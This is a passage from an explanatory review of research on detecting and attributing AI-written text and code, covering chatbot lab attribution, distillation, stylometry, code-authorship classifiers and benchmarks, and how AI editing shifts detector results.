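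### The cues behind the answers

The chatbots' explanations show what they associate with each lab. Desai and colleagues grouped hundreds of thousands of observations from these explanations and kept the ones that a chatbot cited much more often for one lab than for the others.

- GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence instead of inventing details, and likes aphorisms. It uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the comma before "and" in a list.
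- Claude treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit and ends its pieces quietly, often returning to the opening. In news articles it puts spaces around its dashes.
- Gemini piles up adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, and its news articles contain invented sources and quotations. It mixes curly and straight quotation marks.

Fable, Opus and Argon largely agreed on these profiles. Sol attributed 93% of all texts to either OpenAI or Anthropic, and DeepSeek attributed 99%. The traits these two cited as signs of GPT appeared more often in other labs' texts than in GPT's.

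Ordinary publishing would remove some of the cues. Word processors turn straight quotation marks into curly ones, and a copy-editor may add commas or close up dashes. Desai and colleagues did not test how much accuracy falls when such marks are made uniform. One of Fable's explanations for attributing a story to Gemini included mixed apostrophes as one reason and described them as a much more specific sign than the style, but a chatbot's explanation may not accurately describe how it reached its answer.

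A model's ability to identify the lab behind a text does not seem to depend on recognising its own writing. Opus named Anthropic for all the texts by its predecessor, Opus 5, but for only 84% of its own. Fable was about equally good at identifying all three big labs. DeepSeek's model never named DeepSeek for its own lab's texts.

### Models newer than the detector

One reason chatbots fail to name exact models is that they can recognise a model's style only if their training data contained enough of its writing, or enough discussion of it. Fable's knowledge ends in June 2026, so it could not have known GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon by name. But it almost never named even the eight 2026 models that came out by the end of April. It probably takes a year or more for enough labelled examples of a model's writing to collect on the web.

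A chatbot can still identify the lab behind a new release if the lab's style carries over. Fable attributed every text by GPT-6.1 Sol to OpenAI and every text by Gemini 4 Argon to Google. A model's newness is therefore a good explanation for wrong version numbers, but not for attributing Kimi K3 to Anthropic. Each figure in the table is the share of a release's texts for which the chatbot named the right lab.

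| Release | Date | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 57% | 3% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93% | 51% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77% | 29% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | July 2025 | 80% | 53% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | April 2026 | 89% | 68% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | September 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

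Even Fable, which was good at recognising text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, could not recognise text from their successors, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. The chatbots attributed K3 to Claude and both Qwen3.8 models mostly to GPT.

### Convergence of style

Models from different labs may be growing more alike. Several studies that Desai and colleagues cite found that different models produce similar arguments and stories. One of them, by Clark and colleagues, found that recent models from several labs share a style that packs a lot of information into few words and is harder to read. If all models drift toward one style, detectors will have fewer differences to work with, and most of the text they misattribute will be credited to the best-known labs.

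The big three's styles are still far from fully merged, since a chatbot could tell them apart 98% of the time. Stylometry also separates them, without relying on a chatbot's memory. Desai and colleagues compared the models using Burrows's Delta on the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentence length and formatting. In stories, news and op-eds alike, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own lab.

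### Distillation or a fallback guess

Distillation is the third possible cause. A model trained on another model's answers may pick up that model's style as well as its skills. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba of using Claude in this way without permission. Some of the dates it gives fit the errors well. It describes a campaign by Moonshot between May and July 2026 and a 17-day campaign by Zhipu in June and July. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came out in August. US agencies state in a joint advisory that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and the chatbots attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT.

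Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, but Musk was describing his own company. Experimental evidence also suggests that distillation leaves a recognisable style. Ko and colleagues ran ATLAS on the output of publicly available models whose developers had openly distilled them from a known teacher. It identified the teacher every time, even when students of the same teacher had started from different base models. But ATLAS always names one of its candidates, so this result does not show how often it would wrongly name a teacher for a model that never had one.

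The rival explanation is that a chatbot facing an unfamiliar style names a lab it knows, which certainly happens. Opus attributed 88% of Kimi K2's texts to Claude and Argon attributed 93%, although Fable could recognise Moonshot as the source of more than half. When explaining most of the open-weight texts they attributed to Claude, the chatbots mentioned few of the traits that set Claude apart, so they seem to have been guessing.

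Fable, Opus and Argon all noted the same dry wit in texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as in Claude's, and Argon also noted the spaced dashes. They cited such traits far less often for earlier Kimi and GLM models. But these are impressions, and the chatbots may well have found dry wit because they had already decided that Claude wrote the texts.

Burrows's Delta is a better test because it compares only word counts, so it cannot default to a famous lab's name. Desai and colleagues used it to measure how close each model outside the big three was to Claude and to GPT, then compared the result with the share of its texts that the chatbots attributed to each. The closer a model was to Claude, the more often the chatbots named Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). The two measures also changed together between versions of one lab's model. On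 news and op-eds, MiniMax M2.5 was closest to Claude Sonnet 4.6, while its successor M3 was closest to GPT-5.6 Sol. The chatbots mostly attributed M2.5's texts to Claude and nearly always attributed M3's to GPT.

Every model has a nearest neighbour, so the size of the distance matters too. The newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models, except Qwen3.8 27B, were 0.21 to 0.24 from their nearest Claude or GPT model, while their predecessors were at least 0.27 away. Two random halves of a single model's texts were about 0.2 apart. That would make Kimi K3 nearly as close to a Claude model as a Claude model is to itself, but the comparison probably overstates the similarity. Each half contains fewer texts, and the two halves answer different prompts, which pushes them apart by chance.

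The resemblance could still come from the dense style that all recent models share. To check, the researchers measured six signs of density, such as long strings of nouns, and subtracted the part of each word count or punctuation rate that these signs could predict, which averaged only 6–8%. After the correction, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models to a GPT model. The correction shrank Kimi K3's move toward Claude to 48% of its original size and GLM-5.3's to 71%, but did not shrink the moves toward GPT. The shared style may therefore explain about half of K3's resemblance to Claude, but almost none of Qwen's resemblance to GPT.

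On this evidence, fallback guesses explain many of the errors on older open-weight models, and real similarity explains most of those on the newest ones. Whether distillation caused the similarity is less certain. Models now train on a web full of AI text, so a model could pick up some of Claude's habits without its developer sending Claude a prompt. That would probably happen gradually, but Fable's recognition rate fell from 77% on Kimi K2.6's texts to zero on K3's within three months. A deliberate change in training is a more plausible explanation for such a sudden drop.

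Qwen doesn't fit the distillation account well. Anthropic reported more exchanges from Alibaba than from any other lab, and said that Alibaba had used them to distil Claude into Qwen3.5 through 3.7. But Fable attributed 89% of Qwen3.6's texts to Alibaba, not to Anthropic. Perhaps Alibaba wanted coding or reasoning skills, and the answers it collected contained little ordinary prose. If so, a lab can distil a model without copying its style, and a text that does not read like Claude is only weak evidence that the model that wrote it was not distilled from Claude.

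## Detecting and attributing machine-written code

Programmers have recognisable habits, and researchers were matching programs to their authors long before models wrote code. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2015 classifier that matched contest programs to 1,600 authors with 92% accuracy, and a 2021 classifier that did equally well with 8,903. Detectors made for prose work poorly on code. Pangram does not intend its detector for code, and *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) cites research in which general-purpose AI detectors did barely better than chance on code.

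### What carries style in code

Most programs could be written in many ways that make no difference to the computer, so the choices among them show the author's habits. Researchers usually measure these features:

- Names. One author writes `total_price` where another writes `totalPrice` or `tp`. Analysts count the average length of names and the share in each format.
- Comments, which are notes that the computer ignores. Authors differ in how many they write, how they phrase them, and whether they give a comment its own line or put it at the end of a line of code.
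- Layout, such as tabs or spaces, blank lines and the position of brackets.
- The shape of the syntax tree. Before running a program, software breaks it down into nested parts: a loop may contain a test, which contains a comparison. Analysts count the kinds of parts, which parts contain which, and how deep the nesting goes. Renaming a variable or moving a bracket changes none of these counts.
- Error handling and libraries. Some authors check for empty or invalid input before doing anything else, and some call a ready-made function where others write a loop.

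Models differ in these habits too. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen the same programming exercises. Claude tended to use longer names and ChatGPT shorter ones. DeepSeek and Qwen used names like `total_price` more often than the other two, although the Java convention is `totalPrice`. Qwen's programs were typically the shortest. When the prompt asked for comments, ChatGPT wrote the fewest and put more of them at the ends of lines.

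### One function, written twice

These two invented Python functions both return the average of the positive numbers in a list, or 0 if there are none.

```python
def average_positive(numbers):
    """Return the average of the positive numbers in a list."""
    # Keep only the positive values
    positive_numbers = [number for number in numbers if number > 0]

    # Avoid division by zero
    if not positive_numbers:
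        return 0

    return sum(positive_numbers) / len(positive_numbers)
```

```python
def avgpos( xs ):
  s=0; n=0
  for x in xs:
    if x>0: s+=x; n+=1
  return s/n if n else 0
```

Many programmers run their code through a formatter, a program that rewrites the layout according to fixed rules. Black, a popular formatter for Python, leaves the first function unchanged and turns the second into this:

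```python
def avgpos(xs):
    s = 0
    n = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            s += x
            n += 1
    return s / n if n else 0
```

| Feature | First function | Second, as written | Second, after formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces per level of indentation | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Lines | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Average length of names | 11.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Comments and descriptions | 3 | 0 | 0 |
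| Deepest nesting | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The formatter removes the cramped spacing and the doubled-up lines, which were the second author's most unusual habits. It leaves the names, the missing comments and the method unchanged. If another tool deleted all comments and replaced every name with a single letter, only the method would still differ. The first function builds a list and divides its sum by its length, while the second keeps a running total and a count. Thousands of people would write it either way, so the code would then contain almost no evidence about its author.

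### What else removes the differences

Strict syntax leaves an author few choices. For example, nearly every person and every model writes an opening bracket after `for i in range`. Companies often also set a house style for names, comments and error handling, and a model that follows it will write code that looks like everyone else's on the project.

Small and simple tasks also leave little room for style, because they have only a few sensible solutions. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart the four models they studied, and on mathematics and logic exercises its F1 was 0.85 for the easy ones and 0.90 for the medium and hard ones. They suggest that models write nearly identical answers to easy exercises. However, easy text-processing exercises were slightly easier to attribute than hard ones.

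Chauhan and Nur's detector made errors in both directions. It flagged a human's two-line function, which sorted a list and returned the first half, as machine-written, and it passed a GPT-4 function as human, apparently because the comments read like a tutorial. A person judging by eye might have judged both the other way, expecting machines to write long, heavily commented functions. Length is also an unreliable clue. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, found that in the training data for the competition both teams entered, machine-written code was longer than human code on average but shorter in C++ and Java.

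### Human or machine, in ten languages

Gurioli, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli trained a single classifier for ten programming languages (*Is This You, LLM?*, SANER software-engineering conference, 2025). The human code came from Rosetta Code, a website where volunteers solve the same tasks in many languages. The machine code came from StarCoder2, an open-weight model, which translated the volunteers' solutions from one language into another. Each task had both a human and a machine solution, so the classifier could not tell them apart by the task. The researchers also trimmed the blank space around every snippet, because StarCoder2 left recognisable patterns there.

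The classifier was right 84.1% of the time on average, ranging from 79.3% for Python and JavaScript to 89.4% for Go. Each language had only about 190 test snippets, so a five-point gap between two languages could be chance. Separate classifiers for each language were about five points more accurate on average.

Translation gave the machine code unusual features that the classifiers could use to detect it. For example, when StarCoder2 translated a line of Python that used the built-in function `len`, it wrote a new Java method called `len`, although a Java programmer would simply read the array's length. Single-language classifiers trained on code translated from Kotlin lost about 18 points on code translated from other languages. Mixing the source languages in training reduces this problem, but it doesn't train the classifier on other models or kinds of prompt. On Python code that ChatGPT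 had written from plain descriptions, the multilingual classifier was 72.8% accurate, compared with 98% for a classifier trained on that collection.

### A harder test

*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 2 million samples in nine programming languages. The machine-written samples come from 77 models in 11 families. It extends an earlier collection called Droid. The researchers trained a range of classifiers on three tasks and also prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 chatbot, on a 5% sample. All scores are macro-F1.

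| Task | Possible labels | Guessing | Best trained classifier | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or machine | 2 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Human or which model family | 12 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Human, machine, mixed, or machine imitating a human | 4 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

Every trained classifier did worse than guessing at detecting machine-written code. Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no training, scored 0.45, slightly below guessing. The classifiers had trained on Python, Java and C++ solutions to algorithm exercises, but the test also included five other languages, research code and general-purpose software. They averaged 0.63 on algorithm exercises in the languages they had trained on, 0.42 on exercises in new languages, and about 0.2 on the new kinds of software, whether or not the language was new.

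Six of the classifiers scored exactly 0.1802 because they labelled all the code machine-written, including the 78% that people wrote. A classifier gets that score if it gives every sample the rarer of two labels and that label covers 22% of the test. The rarer label must be "machine", because Orel and colleagues found human samples that every classifier had labelled machine-written.

Orel and colleagues found no obvious machine-like traits, such as verbose comments or odd names, in the human code that every classifier got wrong. They conclude that this code differed from the human code in the training data. The neural classifiers also relied heavily on boilerplate from programming contests, such as `class Solution`. Research code tends to contain long explanatory comments, which contest solutions lack, and such text often led the classifiers to label code as machine-written.

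One of the simplest trained classifiers performed best on this task. It was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups of samples, and it used only the frequencies of words and short word sequences. The words include variable names, whose patterns carry over between programming languages. Adding syntax-tree features made the classifier much worse, probably because the new kinds of software had differently shaped trees.

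Gemini, which had no training for the task, did better than all the trained classifiers. Chatbots have since become much better at judging prose, so this test would be worth repeating with a model from late 2026.

### Naming the family

The 12-label task is harder, but the best classifier, a neural network called ModernBERT, did much better than chance. It recognised 99.6% of the human samples and 80.7% of OpenAI's. OpenAI's samples all came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so their style was fairly uniform, while the other families had six models on average. ModernBERT identified the right family for only 7% of DeepSeek's samples and 18% of Gemini's, and it attributed more than half of Gemini's to Gemma, Google's other series.

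It also labelled 48% of the samples from the StarCoder family as human. That family includes several base models, and Llama's base versions also wrote more human-like prose than its instruction-trained ones.

Identifying a model's family from its code is even harder when the classifier was not trained on that model. The classifiers' average macro-F1 was 0.15 for models in the training data and 0.05 for other models from the same families. These averages include several classifiers that had learned almost nothing, but they give no sign that a family's models share a lasting coding style.

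On the four-label task, ModernBERT correctly labelled 77% of the human code and 78% of the fully machine-written code. It labelled 58% of the mixed samples as fully machine-written. Many of these were human programs that a Llama model had rewritten.

### Picking a model from a list

Scores can be much higher when the test is a choice among a few known models. Bisztray and colleagues built LLM-AuthorBench, a set of 32,000 C programs from eight models. They wrote 300 templates, such as one asking for a program that sorts a given number of integers, and filled in the details to make 4,000 tasks. Each model did every task. They discarded code that did not compile and kept an equal number of programs from each model.

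They then trained a classifier on 80% of the programs. It distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy, although both come from OpenAI. Choosing among GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, it was 95.4% accurate. A much simpler method, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached 90.8% after less than a minute of training.

Comments were the most useful clue. In one pair of programs that print a message, GPT-4o wrote comments explaining what each line did and GPT-4.1 wrote none. Removing comments from the data lowered the accuracy of BERT, a general-purpose language network, from 92.7% to 85.5% on the five models. Adding or removing measures of program structure changed the simpler classifiers' accuracy on the two GPT models by at most about 0.4 percentage points.

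The test programs closely resembled the training programs. Each model answered each template about 13 times with different details, so for almost every test program, the classifier had probably seen the same model solve nearly the same problem. As a check, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were given completely new tasks. The classifier attributed the results correctly, with 99% and 100% confidence, though these figures don't measure its accuracy.

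### Twenty models and a minifier

In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also done this earlier work, extended it to 20 models. They had each model do 250 web-server tasks ten times each, such as writing a service that shortens web addresses. They kept only valid programs, 50,000 in all.

They also tested whether attribution still works after code has been through the tools web developers use to shrink it. A minifier removes comments, spaces and line breaks, and a mangler also shortens names, so that `shortenUrl` might become `a`. The results for minified and mangled code were nearly identical, and the table gives those for mangled code. An obfuscator scrambles a program to make it hard to read. The last column covers programs that software had obfuscated and then partly restored.

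| Candidate models | Guessing | Original code | Mangled | Obfuscated, then restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, all from OpenAI | 20% | 95.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 93.6% | 89.7% | 89.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 79.9% |

These results are for CodeT5-JSA, the researchers' own classifier. The paper's summary gives slightly higher figures for the original code, 94.6% with ten models and 88.5% with twenty. On a separate set of five models from different companies, even plain BERT reached 97.9%. The classifiers mostly confused closely related models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

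With twenty models to choose from and no readable names or comments in the code, the classifier was still 84% accurate, so it must have used something other than surface style. Tihanyi and colleagues think it used dataflow, the way a program passes data from one variable to another. They scored how much dataflow two programs shared, from 0 to 1, and the median was 0.40 for programs by the same model and 0.19 for programs by different models.

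Another explanation is that the classifier has memorized how each model solves each of the 250 tasks. With ten attempts per task and a random 80/20 split, the training data would contain about seven other programs by the same model for the same task as a given test program. Minifying does not hide the solution. The researchers partly tested this explanation by collecting 500 new programs for unseen tasks directly from OpenAI. A classifier for the five OpenAI models lost only one or two points on them. Memorization therefore explains little of the result on original code, at least for OpenAI's models. But they did not repeat the check on minified code, where names and comments can't help and the solution matters more.

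Both studies were closed-set, and neither included code written by people.

### A public competition

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same language-processing task. ACL's *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, the call for participation, lists schools, hiring tests and software security as reasons to detect machine-written code. Its contacts, Preslav Nakov and Daniil Orel, also worked on AICD Bench. Teams could enter a contest to tell human code from machine code, one to label code as human or from one of ten model families, and one that included mixed and disguised code.

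The human-or-machine contest had 500,000 training samples. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), about 457,000 were in Python, and all were short solutions to algorithm problems. The test added five languages as well as research and production code. Ispas and Nisioi placed sixth of 81 teams with a macro-F1 of 0.737. They trained on two languages at a time and tested on the third to see how their classifiers handled an unfamiliar language. They also deleted leftover formatting that chatbots put around code, since it would have revealed which samples were machine-written. On a labelled part of the test, their best classifier misclassified 14% of samples in C++ and Java, 19% in C and 20% in JavaScript.

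Chauhan and Nur report a score of 0.993 on validation data similar to the training data and 0.845 on test data. They trained their classifier on three versions of each program: the original, one with all names, text and numbers replaced by placeholders, and one that could include fragments of ordinary text. The training penalised the classifier for classifying the versions differently. Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report 0.994 on data similar to the training data but only 0.353 on the test data. Their classifier detected 88% of the machine-written code, but only 22% of the samples it flagged were machine-written.

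These last two results are not directly comparable, because the teams probably scored different samples. A precision of 22% with a recall of 88% is possible only if at most a quarter of the test samples were machine-written, but Chauhan and Nur's figures for each class imply that about half of theirs were. The official ranking is therefore a better guide to how well detection worked.

Even with the more favourable figures, a detector would produce many false accusations. Chauhan and Nur's detector flagged 93.8% of machine-written code and 24% of human code. If machines wrote 100 of 1,000 files, it would flag about 94 of those 100 and 216 of the 900 human-written files, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong. Chauhan and Nur say that a person must review any verdict with serious consequences.

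Naming the model family was much harder. Ispas and Nisioi scored 0.422 and placed seventh of 34 teams. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026, *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*) entered an adapted prose detector in all three contests. They describe their results as competitive but well behind those of the best teams.

### Why attribution scores differ so much

A classifier choosing among twenty models for JavaScript code reached 86% accuracy, while the seventh-best team at SemEval scored a macro-F1 of 0.42 with only eleven labels. The number of candidates therefore cannot explain the gap.

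Class imbalance explains part of it. In the SemEval data for this contest, people wrote 442,000 of the 500,000 training samples, while the smallest model families had about 2,000 each. A classifier that labels every sample human is right 88.4% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.085 because it scores zero on ten of the eleven labels. Chauhan and Nur's first classifier did almost exactly this, with 88.4% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.086. They then weighted mistakes on rare families more heavily during training, which raised macro-F1 on the validation data to 0.345 and lowered accuracy to 78.7%. LLM-AuthorBench and the JavaScript study had equal numbers of samples from every model, so a classifier could not reach high accuracy by always choosing the same label.

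Ispas and Nisioi also gave more weight to rare families, and their score was still low. Their classifiers recognised OpenAI's code with an F1 of at least 0.80 but had an F1 of at most 0.11 on DeepSeek's, though DeepSeek had over 4,000 training samples, more than each of three other families. Having few samples is therefore only part of the problem. The classifiers often mistook Qwen, Phi, Llama, Granite and OpenAI for one another. Chauhan and Nur suggest that these families write similar code because they were trained on much the same public code and have similar designs, and because contest problems have few good solutions.

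Family labels are also broader than the single-model labels in the JavaScript study. A family in SemEval or AICD Bench can include small and large models, old and new ones, and base and instruction-trained ones, so a classifier has to find something they share. Identifying the family of an unseen model is even harder, as the drop from 0.15 to 0.05 in AICD Bench suggests.

Attribution is easier in the smaller studies, LLM-AuthorBench and the JavaScript study, because every model answered the same instructions in the same format. AICD Bench mixes several ways of producing code, including answering an instruction and completing a function from its description. One model's code can therefore vary as much from prompt to prompt as it differs from another model's. Code from real projects would vary even more, since existing files and house rules differ too.

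Programming languages missing from the training data do the most harm to a detector's ability to tell machine-written code from human-written code. They explain little of the weak attribution results at SemEval, because the training data for the attribution contest already covered eight languages.

### Separating the task from the style

Much of the information a classifier gets from a program reflects the task, so two models' sorting programs may look more alike than a sorting program and a web server by the same model. Guo and colleagues designed a method called DCAN to remove the task-dependent information before attributing the code to a model.

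1. A network pretrained on code, UniXcoder, turns each program into a list of 768 numbers, h.
2. A smaller network computes from h a second list, c, meant to represent the task.
3. The method subtracts one from the other, s = h − c, and a classifier names the model from s alone.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and for the same exercise Claude's program gave (5, 2) and Qwen's gave (5, −1). If the smaller network computes (5, 0) for both, subtracting this leaves remainders of (0, 2) and (0, −1), which differ only because different models wrote the programs.

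Training has two goals, which the method combines in a single penalty:

penalty = classification error + 0.2 × average of [1 − cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)]

The average covers pairs of programs that solve the same exercise. The second term is zero when the task parts of all solutions to an exercise point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1. This term pushes what the programs have in common into c, and the first term pushes what identifies the model into s.

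Guo and colleagues tested DCAN on 91,804 programs in C, Go, Java and Python, half with comments and half without. They trained on programs for 2,641 exercises and tested on programs for 228 others, so a classifier could not succeed by remembering how a model had solved a particular exercise. Without comments, DCAN was 92.7% accurate at choosing among the four models, compared with 89.2% for GPTSniffer, an older code detector that the researchers adapted to this task. With comments, the figures were 98.4% and 95.8%.

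Most of that advantage seems to come from something other than the separation. On Java code without comments, the classifier was 92.7% accurate when it used the full list h and 93.2% when it used only s, a difference of about five programs out of some 900 tested. The separation did work as intended, since a classifier that used only c was 24.9% accurate, no better than guessing among four options. But the classifier that used the full list had apparently learned to ignore the task without it. DCAN led GPTSniffer by 2.1 points on the same code, and the rest of that lead probably comes from the pretrained network or the training settings.

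DCAN's accuracy with little training data is more useful, because an examiner who needs to add a newly released model may be able to collect only a few hundred samples at first. With only a tenth of the Java training programs, DCAN had an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for CodeGPTSensor, another adapted detector.

Guo and colleagues also trained DCAN on three of the languages and tested it on the fourth. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

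| Language missing from training | Accuracy without comments | Accuracy with comments |
|---|---|---|
| C | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| Go | 83.9% | 96.7% |
| Java | 84.9% | 90.3% |
| Python | 69.7% | 93.5% |

C, Go and Java look fairly similar, with curly brackets around each block of code, so coding habits in one carry over to another. Python marks blocks by indentation, and the classifier did much worse on it unless the programs had comments. Comments are in ordinary English, and a model seems to phrase them in much the same way in every programming language. But anyone can delete them without changing what the program does.

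## How editing changes the evidence

Most of the tests so far compared a person's text or code with a model's, but much real writing is a mixture. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests asked the model to edit, criticise or translate text the user had supplied. A model may edit a person's draft, a person may edit a model's draft, or one model may rewrite another's text. Detectors' scores respond differently in each case, so an examiner who doesn't know which one happened can easily misread them.

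### A model edits a person's draft

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* is the largest comparison of generated and edited prose. Shan, Lee and Hao collected about 45,000 English encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, scientific abstracts, answers to questions and short stories. People wrote a ninth of these texts, and eight open-weight models wrote the rest. The researchers then had three of the models edit 1,000 of the human texts using 31 prompts, which ranged from fixing grammar to adding humour, and analysed 273,420 of the edited texts.

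They measured 14 features of each text. Two of these separated human from generated writing most consistently. One was lexical diversity, the type-token ratio described earlier. The other was entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its words:

entropy = −[ p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ ]

Here p₁ is the share of the text taken up by its first distinct word, p₂ the share taken up by the second, and so on. In "the cat saw the dog", "the" has a share of 0.4 and the other three words have 0.2 each, so the entropy is 1.92. A sentence of five different words would have an entropy of 2.32.

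Generated texts had an average entropy one standard deviation above the human average and an average lexical diversity two standard deviations above it. Edited human texts had slightly higher lexical diversity than their originals (by 0.24 standard deviations of the change) but slightly lower entropy (by 0.28). Because generation and editing shifted entropy in opposite directions, a detector trained only on generated text may rely on the wrong signs when applied to edited text.

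Length probably explains some of the difference. Six of the eight kinds of edit shortened the texts on average, and shorter texts tend to have higher diversity and lower entropy whoever wrote them. Entropy fell most after prompts for concision and rose after prompts for more detail.

Shan, Lee and Hao also report that the largest effect of editing was a fall of 3.10 standard deviations in the share of content words. But their breakdown by kind of edit shows almost no change for grammar corrections and an increase for the other seven kinds, so these figures cannot all be right.

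A simple classifier that used the 14 features was 91.7% accurate at separating human from generated texts. Classifiers trained on one model's texts alone were between 92% and 99% accurate for seven of the eight models, but only 79.45% accurate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. In a smaller test, accuracy was 82% for Gemini 3 Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4 mini. These low figures may reflect more human-like writing, but the size of the test also seems to matter. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B was 98% in the main experiment and only about 81% in a separate test with 1,000 prompts. Temperature made little difference in that separate test, where accuracy was 82.2% at 0.3, 80.7% at 0.7 and 79.5% at 1.0.

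Classifiers using the same features separated edited texts from generated ones (AUROC 0.98) much better than from human ones (0.80). At a false-positive rate of 5%, they detected only 34% of the edited texts. The edited texts used for training and testing all came from the same 20 human originals, so the exact figures may not hold for other documents.

### Measuring how much changed

Shan, Lee and Hao measured each edit by its edit ratio. This is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the number of words in the longer version. Suppose a person writes "The results was very good and we are happy", and a model changes it to "The results were excellent and we are pleased". The model replaced three words and deleted one. The original is the longer version, with nine words, so the edit ratio is 4/9, or 0.44.

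The ratio counts changes in word position, so it can be high even when the meaning stays the same. Changing "on Monday it rained" to "it rained on Monday" gives a ratio of 1, the same as replacing every word, because keeping two of the words in place means deleting and reinserting the other two, which takes four edits.

The models were poor at changing a text by the requested amount. Equal numbers of prompts asked for changes of 30%, 50% and 70%, but 87% of the edited texts had a ratio between 0.4 and 0.8, and only 2% had a ratio of 0.2 or less. The corpus therefore contains many rewrites and few of the light corrections that people might consider harmless.

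An examiner usually has only the edited text and cannot compute the edit ratio. Thai and colleagues, three of whom work at Pangram, trained EditLens to estimate the amount of editing without the original:

1. They collected human texts from before the release of large language models in 2022 and had models edit them, using 303 different instructions.
2. They measured how far each edited version was from its original.
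3. They trained a language model with 24 billion parameters to predict that distance from the edited version alone.

Two measures estimate how far an edited text is from the original. One converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then compares the two lists by cosine distance. The other is the share of phrases in the edited text that have no close match in the original. If 50 of 200 phrases have no match, the distance is 0.25. To check the measures, three people familiar with AI writing judged which of two edited versions had more AI editing. Their agreement with one another and with either measure was about 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

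The phrase measure and the edit ratio can give very different results. If a model deletes half of an essay and leaves the rest alone, the edit ratio is 0.5, but the phrase distance is zero because every remaining phrase has a match. No single number can therefore show how much AI changed a text, even to someone who has both versions.

EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with a macro-F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.73 for GPTZero and 0.70 for the version of Pangram available at the time. These test texts were made in the same way as EditLens's training texts. Its score fell to 0.87 on Enron emails and 0.85 on texts by a model missing from its training data.

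Shan, Lee and Hao ran a smaller version of EditLens on all their edited texts. People wrote the first draft of every text in this table, so the correct label is always "AI-edited".

| Edit ratio | Number of texts | Labelled human | Labelled AI-edited | Labelled AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 6,416 | 58.0% | 42.0% | 0.1% |
| 20–40% | 25,789 | 14.4% | 82.8% | 2.8% |
| 40–60% | 96,223 | 4.8% | 77.7% | 17.5% |
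| 60–80% | 141,718 | 1.4% | 59.9% | 38.6% |
| Over 80% | 3,274 | 3.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% |

EditLens almost never labelled lightly edited texts as generated, which matters to writers who only ask for corrections. But it labelled more than a third of the heavily edited texts as generated, although a person had supplied the content. EditLens labelled 40% of the texts edited by Llama as generated, but 12% of those edited by GPT-OSS.

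### What counts as AI-assisted

Whether a detector is right about an edited text depends on how much editing counts as AI assistance. Thai and colleagues looked at examples and decided to count a text as human below a minimum distance (0.03 by cosine, 0.06 by phrases). Pangram also sets a threshold, based on matching phrases. Desai and colleagues count any model edit, however light.

*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) criticises detection datasets across the field for defining AI text in their own ways, sometimes without stating the definition. These definitions often have little to do with what schools or publishers need to know. To study different definitions, the researchers had people write an explanatory text alone for ten minutes, then another in an editor where a model could revise a selected passage or continue the text. The writers could accept or reject each suggestion.

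The definition of AI-generated text affects how accurate detectors seem. Desai and colleagues tested chatbots on human-written texts that a model had polished or rewritten. Leading closed-weight models classified the prose as AI-produced in 77–81% of cases, compared with 96–99% for fully machine-written texts. Four open-weight models did so in only 51–62% of cases.

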